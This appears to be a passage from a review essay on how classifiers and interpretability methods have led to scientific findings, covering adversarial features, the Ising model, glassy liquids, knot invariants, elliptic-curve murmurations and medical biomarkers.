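If the probability is 0.6 for small red fruit and 0.9 for large red fruit, and a quarter of red fruit are small, the probability for red fruit overall is 0.825. Averaging over the sizes of all fruit, half of which are small, would give 0.75, which describes how the network behaves on an unrealistic mixture of red fruit. Many interpretability methods mix features in this way, which can be useful for checking a model but is misleading for someone who wants to learn about fruit.

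Two errors remain because the trained network differs from the ideal one and researchers have only a limited sample of red fruit to average over. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both errors by resampling the data. In their example, a network predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades and other information. The estimated relationship between the two grades was clear for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20. Outside that range it was very uncertain, mostly because of the network rather than the sample. Their combined estimate assumes that networks trained on different samples would be right on average, which nobody can test.

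This method partly meets the fourth condition without a new experiment, but only for associations in the population that supplied the data. It can show that students who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at mathematics, but not whether tutoring them in Portuguese would improve their mathematics. Posner and colleagues describe a similar gap in models of single cells, where researchers found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which.

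Freiesleben and colleagues also admit that scientists can't easily express a question about images in terms of pixels. Encoded structure may help. If a direction in the fruit network separates two kinds of apple, researchers can calculate a photograph's position along that direction. They can then measure how that position relates to sweetness in new apples, without first settling whether the network represents sweetness.

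### Useful features that people cannot see

Some features predict categories well but mean nothing to people. By 2019, researchers had known for years that a classifier could confidently mislabel an image after changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues traced this weakness to features that do predict the category. If the two categories are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful when $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]$ is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if small changes $\delta$ to the images can reverse the relationship:

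$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

For example, suppose that each of the 10,000 pixels in a photograph is brighter by 0.01 on average for apples and darker by 0.01 for pears. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody could see the difference, but the sum of the pixels averages 100 for apples and −100 for pears, with a standard deviation of 50, so its sign gives the right answer 97.7 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel of an apple photograph by 0.02 would be just as hard to see, but would usually change the answer to pear.

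Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training images so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled the images to match. To a person, they looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on them still classified about 63 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Because the changes came from a trained classifier, the new network may have learned from that classifier, much as a student network does in distillation, but what it learned still worked on real photographs.

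In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner responded that these features might be real properties of objects that people can't perceive, or artefacts of the way networks process images, and that even artefacts can deserve study. Lens flare in a photograph comes from the way light interacts with the camera, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. Discarding such patterns can waste information, though they can mislead people who rely on them without understanding how they arise.

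An artefact can therefore become evidence about the subject once people understand how it arises, which makes the first condition harder to apply. In the pixel example, apples might reflect slightly more light than pears, or the photographer might have opened the curtains before photographing the apples. Both explanations fit the photographs equally well. Measuring the fruit under a fixed lamp would help decide between them.

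### A classifier trained before Darwin

Suppose that in 1850, nine years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, naturalists had trained a classifier on pictures of thousands of animals, labeled only with species names. Suppose also that the distances between species in its last layer matched the tree of descent that biologists have since worked out. Would the naturalists have discovered common descent?

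They could have found that the distances formed a tree without having any idea of ancestry. For any four species $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, they could calculate three sums:

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d), \qquad d(a,c)+d(b,d), \qquad d(a,d)+d(b,c)$$

Four species can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. If the distances are lengths along the branches of a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Suppose dogs and wolves are 2 units apart, horses and donkeys are 4 apart, and every other pair is 11 apart. The sums are then 6, 22 and 22, so a tree fits. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 give 2, 2 and 2.83, so no tree fits them. If neural collapse had made all the species equally distant, all three sums would be equal, and the tree would be a star with no branching to interpret.

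The naturalists could have stated this result and tested it on new species, but much of it would not have been new. In *Systema Naturae*, first published in 1735, Carl Linnaeus had grouped species into genera, genera into orders and orders into classes. The classifier would have added detail and numerical distances. But nested groups don't imply common ancestors. Linnaeus also arranged minerals in nested groups, and many naturalists thought the order among living things reflected a plan of creation.

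Neither Linnaeus's groups nor the classifier's distances explain the pattern. Darwin proposed that groups nest within one another because species inherit characteristics from shared ancestors and change as they diverge. This implied things that no picture of a living animal could show, such as the existence of fossils intermediate between groups. Posner and colleagues use a flagpole to illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the reverse, but only the pole explains the shadow. Similarly, the classifier's distances might help someone work out lines of descent, but descent explains the distances.

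An explanation also helps with exceptions. The thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, looked much like a dog but was more closely related to the kangaroo. A classifier trained on pictures might well have placed it near the dogs. Common descent gives people a reason to distrust that resemblance, because distantly related animals that live in similar ways can come to look alike. People can sometimes correct such mistakes without the theory. Linnaeus first classed whales as fish and moved them to the mammals in 1758, a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

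The naturalists would also have had to choose which of the network's layers and which measure of distance to use, and different choices could produce different trees. Unlike Goodfire with Evo 2, they had no known tree to match. The test with three sums would have eliminated some candidates, but several trees might have passed it.

In Olah's view, the network would have contained knowledge about how species are related, and the naturalists would have needed to translate it. In Duede's view, the network would have given them a good reason to look for a cause of the branching. Either way, someone would still have had to propose that the branches were lines of ancestors. In the twentieth century, biologists recovered many of the same branches by comparing the proteins and DNA of living species, evidence that neither Linnaeus nor Darwin had. A naturalist in 1850 who interpreted the classifier's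 distances as ancestry would have had a hypothesis that this evidence could later test.

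## Findings in physics and mathematics that began with a classifier

Physicists and mathematicians can test what they learn from a classifier more easily than the naturalists of 1850 could, because they can often simulate the system, measure it separately or prove a theorem. Some of their classifiers contained the finding, in that the class score turned out to be a meaningful quantity that anyone with the classifier could calculate for a new example. Other classifiers only helped people reach a finding. Their accuracy showed that a relationship existed, or their gradients showed which inputs mattered, and people then worked out a quantity that the classifier had never computed.

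### Magnetisation in the Ising model

The Ising model is a simple description of a magnet. Each point $i$ on a square grid has a spin $s_i$ of 1 or −1, and a grid $S$ has energy

$$E(S) = -\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j$$

where the sum covers neighbouring pairs. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. At low temperatures most spins point the same way, and above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, this order disappears. Physicists distinguish two such phases with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and not in the other. For the Ising model it is the magnetisation, $|m|$, where $m$ is the average spin.

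Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, trained networks on simulated grids of 28 by 28 spins. The training label was "ordered" for temperatures below 1.6 and "disordered" for those above 2.9. Their network applies the same small subnetwork to every patch of the grid, averages the results, and turns the average into a probability. If each patch is a single spin, the subnetwork computes some function $f(s_i)$. Since $s_i^2 = 1$, every such function reduces to $f_0 + f_1 s_i$, so the network's answer can depend only on the average spin. When Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the network's score $\xi$ against the magnetisation, they found

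$$\xi \approx w\,|m| + b$$

When each patch held two neighbouring spins, the score instead followed the average product of neighbouring spins, which gives the negative of the energy per spin.

| What each subnetwork receives | Loss on new grids | Quantity in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring spins | 0.0000001 | Energy |
| One spin | 0.19 | Magnetisation |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.69 | None |

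Both quantities were rediscoveries, and Wetzel and Scherzer confirmed them by comparing them with the known formulas. They trained the network without a formula for the order parameter, but its design helped it find the quantities. The network averages over the grid much as the magnetisation does, and only the version restricted to single spins used the magnetisation.

The physics of the model explains why the energy works better. At temperature $T$, a grid's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(S)/T}$. For a lower temperature $T_1$ and a higher one $T_2$,

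$$\ln\frac{p(S \mid T_1)}{p(S \mid T_2)} = -\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)E(S) + \text{constant}$$

An ideal classifier would base its score on this ratio, so it would need only the energy. Someone who simply trained the most accurate network would therefore not have found the order parameter.

The same equation shows why a classifier determines such a quantity only up to a monotone transformation, which can stretch or bend the scale but keeps the values in order. Choosing different temperatures would change the slope, and mixing several temperatures within each class would turn the straight line into a curve. In every case a grid with lower energy would get a higher "ordered" score, but the size of the score would depend on the simulations.

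Wetzel and Scherzer make a more limited claim. They expect the score to be a linear function of the underlying quantity only near the decision boundary, where the network is undecided. If the boundary is at $|m| = 0.5$, then $m^2$ differs from $|m| - 0.25$ by at most 0.01 when $|m|$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so scores in that range could hardly show whether the network had learned the magnetisation or its square. Scores further from the boundary might favour one, but physicists prefer the magnetisation for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

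Wetzel and Scherzer also studied SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the force that binds quarks. Their networks' classifications relied on the Polyakov loop, a product of variables around a closed path in time. The loop is harder to guess from the raw data than an average spin, but it too was already known to be the order parameter.

### Softness in glassy liquids

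When a liquid freezes into a crystal, its particles settle into a regular pattern. A liquid that cools into a glass slows down dramatically without a noticeable change in structure. Earlier studies had found only weak correlations between the arrangement of particles and their later movements. In *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015) found a strong correlation using a classifier's score. Some of them had already trained a similar classifier to separate "soft" particles, which were likely to move, from "hard" ones.

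The simulated liquid was a mixture of 10,000 particles of two kinds. A set of 166 numbers described each particle's surroundings, including how many neighbours it had at various distances and the angles between them. The training label recorded whether the particle was about to rearrange. The training set contained 6,000 particles that rearranged in the next time step and 6,000 that had stayed in place for about as long as the liquid takes to relax.

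A support vector machine then found the flat boundary that best separated the groups. If $F$ is a particle's list of 166 numbers, its score is

$$S = w \cdot F - b$$

The researchers named this score softness. It is proportional to the particle's distance from the boundary and is positive on the soft side. Of the particles outside the training set that were about to rearrange, 90 per cent had positive softness. The most important numbers were the densities of nearest neighbours of each kind, which alone gave 77 per cent accuracy. Particles with more close neighbours were less soft. This agrees with an older picture in which neighbours form a cage around a particle, so this part of the result was not very surprising.

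The training labels had only two values, but softness also predicted how often a particle would rearrange. As softness rose from −3 to 3, the probability of rearranging increased by several orders of magnitude at low temperatures. For particles of any given softness, this probability followed the Arrhenius relation, which describes processes that have to cross an energy barrier $\Delta E$:

$$P_R(S) = P_0(S)\,e^{-\Delta E(S)/T}$$

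Schoenholz and colleagues found that the barrier and the logarithm of $P_0$ both fell almost linearly with softness:

$$\Delta E = e_0 - e_1 S, \qquad \ln P_0 = \Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1 S$$

Combining the three equations gives

$$\ln P_R = \Sigma_0 - \frac{e_0}{T} + \left(\frac{e_1}{T} - \Sigma_1\right)S$$

The bracket is zero at the temperature $T_0 = e_1/\Sigma_1$, where softness no longer affects how likely a particle is to rearrange. With the invented values $e_1 = 1.6$ and $\Sigma_1 = 2$, $T_0$ is 0.8. A particle of softness 3 would then be about 1,300 times as likely to rearrange as one of softness −3 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 5.6 times as likely at 0.7.

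Schoenholz and colleagues tested this prediction against other researchers' earlier measurements of the onset temperature, below which the characteristic behaviour of glasses appears. They found excellent agreement with $T_0$ at four densities. No training label referred to the onset temperature, and at each density the classifier had trained only on particles from the coldest simulation.

The prediction also avoids the problem with the Ising scores, because the onset temperature does not depend on the scale that the classifier happened to provide. Replacing softness with its cube would keep the particles in the same order, but the barrier would not fall linearly with the cubed value. The lines for particles of different softness would still meet at $T_0$, because renaming the lines does not move them.

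Schoenholz and colleagues also tried to predict how the whole liquid relaxes, measured by the share of particles that have moved less than a set distance after a given time. They first assumed that each particle keeps its softness until it rearranges. This worked fairly well at short times but less well later, especially in colder liquids, mainly because a particle's softness also changes when its neighbours rearrange. When they measured this drift in softness and added it to the model, the predictions agreed closely with the simulations. However, they had measured the drift in those same simulations, so a full theory would still need to explain it.

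Here the classifier contained the new quantity, since softness is its score. A neural network trained on the same task gave similar results, as did other ways of describing a particle's surroundings, which suggests that softness is not an artifact of one method. *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems* (2017) explains that researchers can calculate softness from particle positions in experiments as well as simulations. Later studies cited in *Fragility in Glassy Liquids* (2022) applied it to colloidal liquids, silica and the boundaries between crystal grains.

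### The signature of a knot

Mathematicians classify knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when a knot is bent or stretched. One is the signature, $\sigma$, an integer calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. Others come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, whose lengths and volumes depend only on the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of invariant were related, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric ones (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

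They treated each value of the signature as a category. On new knots, the network chose the right value 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent, and was never wrong by more than 2. To find out which geometric measurements mattered, they calculated how strongly the loss $L$ responded to each input $x_i$, averaged over a dataset $X$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

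Three inputs stood out, and a new network given only those three was just as accurate. They describe the surface of a tube around the knot, which becomes a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side of the parallelogram goes once around the tube and is described by the complex number $\mu$. The other runs once along the knot and has length $\lambda$. The three inputs were the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$ and the length $\lambda$.

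The network did not combine them into a formula. The mathematicians did that, by defining a new quantity that they called the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. For the stevedore knot, $\lambda$ is 3.93 and $\mu$ is $0.72 + 1.02i$, which gives a slope of 1.83, and the signature is 0. The more lopsided knot 12a52 has a slope of −18.61 and a signature of −8. In both cases the slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model given only the slope matched the original network's 78 per cent, so the slope captured everything the network had extracted about the signature.

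The mathematicians then conjectured that the gap between the two is never larger than a linear function of the hyperbolic volume:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2$$

Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it was false. The researchers found counterexamples by building knots from braids of a special form. Their companion paper, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, shows how such exceptions arise. If three strands of a suitable knot are given $q$ full twists, then for large $q$ the slope is about $-9q$ and twice the signature is about $-8q$, each to within a constant. The gap between them therefore grows with $q$, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

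The theorem that they eventually proved includes another geometric measurement that had ranked high in the gradients:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, measures the width of the space around the knot at its narrowest point outside the tube. Heavy twisting makes this radius very small, which allows a large gap. The radius is rarely small in ordinary knots, even those with a large volume, so random samples contained little evidence that the first conjecture was false. The largest gap in the data requires $c$ to be at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough. A second theorem replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for short closed paths that link the knot an odd number of times.

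The proof builds a surface with the knot as its edge and applies an older theorem that calculates the signature from such a surface. It doesn't use the network, so a flaw in the network's training would not weaken the theorem, whereas a flaw in the softness classifier would affect every value of softness. The theorem was new, and Davies and colleagues used it to derive a limit on how simple a surface in four dimensions can be if the knot is its edge. This is apparently the first such limit to come from hyperbolic geometry.

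Gradients also helped with a second problem in *Advancing mathematics*. The network was trained on graphs built from permutations to predict the coefficients of polynomials that mathematicians attach to pairs of permutations. Certain kinds of edge stood out in the gradients, although the network was never given the edge types. This led the mathematicians to a way of dividing each graph into two parts, and they proved a formula that calculates the polynomial from those parts. They also conjectured that many other divisions would work, and checked this on about three million graphs. Proving the conjecture would settle a question that had been open for 40 years.

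### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank measures how extensive its solutions in fractions are. The rank is 0 if there are finitely many of these solutions and at least 1 if there are infinitely many. No method has been proven to calculate the rank of every curve.

For any prime $p$, it is much easier to count solutions by remainders after division by $p$. If a curve has $\#E_p$ solutions of this kind, including one "at infinity", number theorists record

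$$a_p = p + 1 - \#E_p$$

The curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$, for example, has 16 ordinary solutions for $p = 11$. The point at infinity brings the total to 17, so $a_{11} = -5$.

In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022), He, Lee and colleagues represented each curve by its values of $a_p$ for the first 1,000 primes and trained a linear classifier to predict its rank. It was 96.1 per cent accurate at telling rank 0 from rank 1. Experts had suggested that such a classifier might be learning the root number, a sign that is 1 for rank 0 and −1 for rank 1. But the classifier also told rank 0 from rank 2 with 99.6 per cent accuracy, and curves of both ranks should have a root number of 1.

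Three of the researchers had obtained similar results earlier without understanding why the classifiers were so accurate. According to the University of Westminster (2024), they asked Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, to find out. The team applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the $a_p$ that varies most from curve to curve. When they used only curves with similar conductors ($N$, a measure of a curve's complexity), the weights formed a smooth wave. This led them to average $a_p$ over all the curves of each rank, one prime at a time.

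These averages also oscillate. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give values for curves with conductors between 200 and 400, grouped by whether the rank is even or odd:

| Prime $p$ | Average $a_p$, even rank | Average $a_p$, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists expected elliptic curves of higher rank to have more solutions and therefore lower values of $a_p$. But at $p = 53$, the average $a_p$ for odd-rank curves is higher than for even-rank curves. The researchers named the pattern "murmurations", after the shifting flocks of starlings. They later compared conductor ranges with no curves in common, and the peaks and crossings appeared in the same places after they scaled the primes to match.

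*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial that trains classifiers on similar data, notes that the pattern is invisible in any single curve. At $p = 53$, the values of $a_p$ for different curves have a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt p$, or about 7, while the even and odd averages differ by only 3. But with 256 even and 190 odd cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7.

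This is the clearest case of a classifier leading to a finding that it did not itself encode. A rank classifier scores one curve at a time, whereas the murmuration is a property of hundreds or thousands of curves together. The classifier's high accuracy showed that $a_p$ must differ systematically between curves of different ranks, so it made sense to look at the averages. He et al. report that more sophisticated tools for interpreting the classifiers did detect murmurations, but mostly showed Mestre–Nagao sums, weighted sums of $a_p$ that number theorists already used to estimate rank. Interpreting the classifiers directly would therefore mainly have rediscovered these sums.

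Part of the reason is probably that a good linear classifier gives less weight to a prime whose $a_p$ varies more. If it divided the difference between the averages by the variance, which is about $p$, the weight would be 0.23 at $p = 13$ and 0.06 at $p = 53$, so the first stretch of the wave would outweigh the later oscillations. The main classifiers were also trained on conductors from 1 to 100,000. The wave's position depends on the conductor, so mixing so many of them would blur it.

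Seeing the averages required no theorem, and experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that people could have noticed them in data from the 1950s. Explaining them has been much harder. *Murmurations* (Zubrilina, 2023) proves an explicit formula for the averages in a related family, modular forms. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form of weight 2, but the forms that come from elliptic curves are only a small part of the family, so the family's average does not determine the average for elliptic curves.

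Mathematicians have kept extending the proofs to other families. Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, lists Dirichlet characters and Maass forms among the settings where murmurations had appeared. Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations in the depth aspect*, calculated the pattern for modular forms whose level, the counterpart of the conductor, is an odd power of a fixed odd prime. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026) found the same limit for even powers. *Murmurations of quadratic and cubic characters over function fields* (2026) covers a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. The corresponding result for quadratic characters over whole numbers still assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

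For elliptic curves themselves, Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, proposed the first explicit formula. They order curves by height, which depends on the size of the coefficients, because almost no statistical results exist for curves ordered by conductor. For each curve they add up $\epsilon a_p$, where $\epsilon$ is the root number, over primes between $C_1 N$ and $C_2 N$. They divide by approximately the number of such primes, up to a constant, and average over all curves of height at most $X$:

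$$\mathbb{E}_{H(E)\le X}\left[\frac{\ln\!\left(N\,\frac{C_1+C_2}{2}\right)}{N}\sum_{C_1N<p\le C_2N}\epsilon\,a_p\right]$$

They conjecture that as $X$ grows, this average approaches the integral, from $C_1$ to $C_2$, of a sum of Bessel functions, which oscillate somewhat like sine waves. With $u = p/N$, the first term is

$$2\pi\sqrt{u}\;J_1(4\pi\sqrt{u})$$

The Bessel functions come from an equation that every elliptic curve satisfies. This equation converts sums of $\epsilon a_n$ for $n$ near the conductor into sums that start from $n = 1$, and averaging over curves then removes most of the terms. The first term changes sign at $u \approx 0.09$ and $u \approx 0.31$. In the data for conductors between 200 and 400, the even-rank averages change sign near $p = 30$ and $p = 81$. Dividing by a typical conductor of 300 gives ratios of 0.10 and 0.27, which are fairly close given that the data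 include so few curves and order them differently.

Sawin and Sutherland tested the full conjecture on curves of height up to $2^{28}$ and found good agreement, apart from a slight downward bias that seems to fade as the height increases. They proved a version that replaces primes with whole numbers that have no small prime factors and uses smooth weights instead of the sharp limits $C_1$ and $C_2$. They consider a proof for primes alone very difficult and call the prospects for even a partial result in the original ordering "grim".

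*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) has since refined their simpler theorem, which sums over all whole numbers. In Kumar's version, the range of $n/N$ can shrink as the height limit $X$ increases, provided its width shrinks more slowly than $X^{-3/10}$. No one has yet proved a formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves over primes, where the pattern first appeared.

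## Medical classifiers and signals that doctors had not described

Physicists can rerun a simulation and mathematicians can look for a proof, but someone who finds a new sign of disease in a classifier has to check it on more patients. Those patients come from hospitals that differ in whom they test, how they handle samples and which scanners they use, and a network can learn these differences as easily as it learns the disease.

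### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, dated 28 January 2026, describes a joint study with Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for brain diseases. The two companies conclude that the lengths of DNA fragments in a blood sample help show whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. They examined fragment length because of what they found inside a neural network.

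Dying cells release their DNA into the blood in short pieces. In a living cell, DNA wraps around protein cores, with about 147 letters around each core, and another protein holds about 20 more letters in place. These proteins shield the DNA from enzymes that cut it. As a result, the most common fragment length in blood plasma is about 167 letters, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*. Tumours tend to release shorter fragments, and cancer researchers already study fragment length as a way to detect cancer early. Research on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes a cell uses.

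Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl mark. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes the training data as proprietary. To build a disease classifier, Prima Mente used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier combines Pleiades's representations of a person's DNA fragments into one representation for each of many regions of the genome, then combines those into a single representation of the person, from which it predicts the diagnosis. Its training labels did not include fragment length.

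Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes could decode a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but not its place in the genome. Decoding length means little by itself, because length is the number of letters in the input. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

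Goodfire also found that the model's representations of fragments follow a U-shaped curve as the fragments get longer. Goodfire suggests that the model represents some biologically important lengths with special precision. The evidence for this is hard to assess because Goodfire describes the curvature near 167 letters as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire built a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements $x_i$ to get the log-odds of disease:

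$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The candidates were seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which made 2,478 measurements for each of 81 people. If none were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still differ between the groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. This removes unstable choices, but a coincidence among these 81 people would turn up in most of the resamples too, so the real test was a separate group of 25 people from another study, OPTIMA.

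Goodfire reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, there would be 156 ways to pair a person who had it with one who did not, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the person with Alzheimer's scored higher in about 122 of those pairs.

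| What the simple classifier uses | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire says that fragment length generalised better than the other two kinds of measurement, but the intervals for length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. The difference could still be real despite the overlap. If the two errors were independent, the interval widths would imply a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference of 0.23, so chance could easily explain it. The errors may be related, since both figures come from the same 25 people, so an interval for the difference itself would be more informative. With about 330 people, evenly divided, the interval for an AUROC of 0.78 would narrow to roughly 0.73–0.83.

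Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.41–0.62). It takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned a peculiarity of the Oxford samples would probably fail on Parkinson's data too.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because it tracks the disease or something else, such as how people collected the data. To reduce differences between batches, it replaced each region's measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters, and a delay in processing the blood shortens every fragment by 5 letters, the ranks stay the same. A delay that affected one region more than another could still change them. Goodfire has not yet shown a biological mechanism that would support the disease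 explanation.

Goodfire's particular regions and measures may be new, even if the general idea of applying fragment patterns to Alzheimer's was not. Goodfire says that nobody had done this systematically, but *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (2025), a review, describes an earlier comparison of plasma from people with and without the disease. The total amount of DNA was similar, but the fragmentation patterns differed notably. Another review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (2025), includes neurodegenerative diseases among those in which fragment patterns might be useful.

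Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer. PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* reports Goodfire's funding. Prima Mente is testing Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Goodfire says experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

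### Tumour cells beside fat

A feature of colorectal cancer has had much more testing. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 cases of stage II or III disease. The labels recorded how long doctors had followed each patient and whether the patient had died of the cancer. The network is not strictly a classifier, because it gives each case $X$ a risk score $f(X)$, but its training uses a familiar formula. It maximises

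$$\prod_{i:\,O_i=1}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j\ge T_i} e^{f(X_j)}}$$

where $O_i = 1$ means that patient $i$ died of the cancer, and $T_i$ is the time of death or of the last follow-up. Each fraction is a softmax over the patients still under observation at that time, instead of over categories. If three such patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives the first a probability of 0.67 of being the one who dies.

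The model's AUROC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 in two sets of new cases. Nine standard clinical features, including the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in its risk scores. To find out what else affected the scores, Wulczyn and colleagues grouped small squares of tissue into 200 clusters, using their representations in a second network that measures how similar two images are. They then measured how much of each cluster every case contained. These amounts explained 73 per cent of the variation in risk scores in one set and 80 per cent in the other.

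One cluster, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour-adipose feature, showed small clumps of tumour cells beside fat. The cells had lost much of the structure of normal tissue. The survival network gave these squares an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster and 1.03 for squares in which pathologists had marked cancer invading lymph or blood vessels, an established danger sign. The amount of the feature in a case predicted five-year survival with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two sets, nearly as well as the whole network did.

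The feature predicted survival even among tumours in the same category of depth in the bowel wall. This comparison matters because a tumour can reach fat by growing deeper, and doctors already knew that depth affects survival. People could also learn to see the feature. Five participants, two of them pathologists in this field, identified it in 87 to 95.5 per cent of 200 test images.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested whether pathologists could use the feature to predict survival. Two pathologists studied examples of it and examined slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates between two groups, so a ratio of 2 means that one group dies at twice the rate of the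 other. The ratios account for cancer stage and cover deaths from any cause.

| Tumour-adipose feature | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 (reference) | |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

As their main planned analysis, L'Imperio and colleagues pooled the last two groups and compared them with the first two. The hazard ratio was 1.55 (interval 1.07–2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself it was 1.86, but there were only 36 such deaths, and the interval (0.95–3.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers describe the risk as rising with the amount of the feature. Their table fits a threshold at least as well, because the two middle groups did no worse than patients without the feature, though both groups are small.

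The pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90 per cent of cases. Because it was not widespread in most patients, they would have agreed on about two-thirds of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69, similar to the values for signs that pathologists already use. The pathologists in the study also used glass slides and ordinary microscopes, so a quirk of the digital scanners could not have produced their result. Google helped to fund and design the study, and several of its employees took part, but L'Imperio and colleagues report that these employees did not have access to the complete data.

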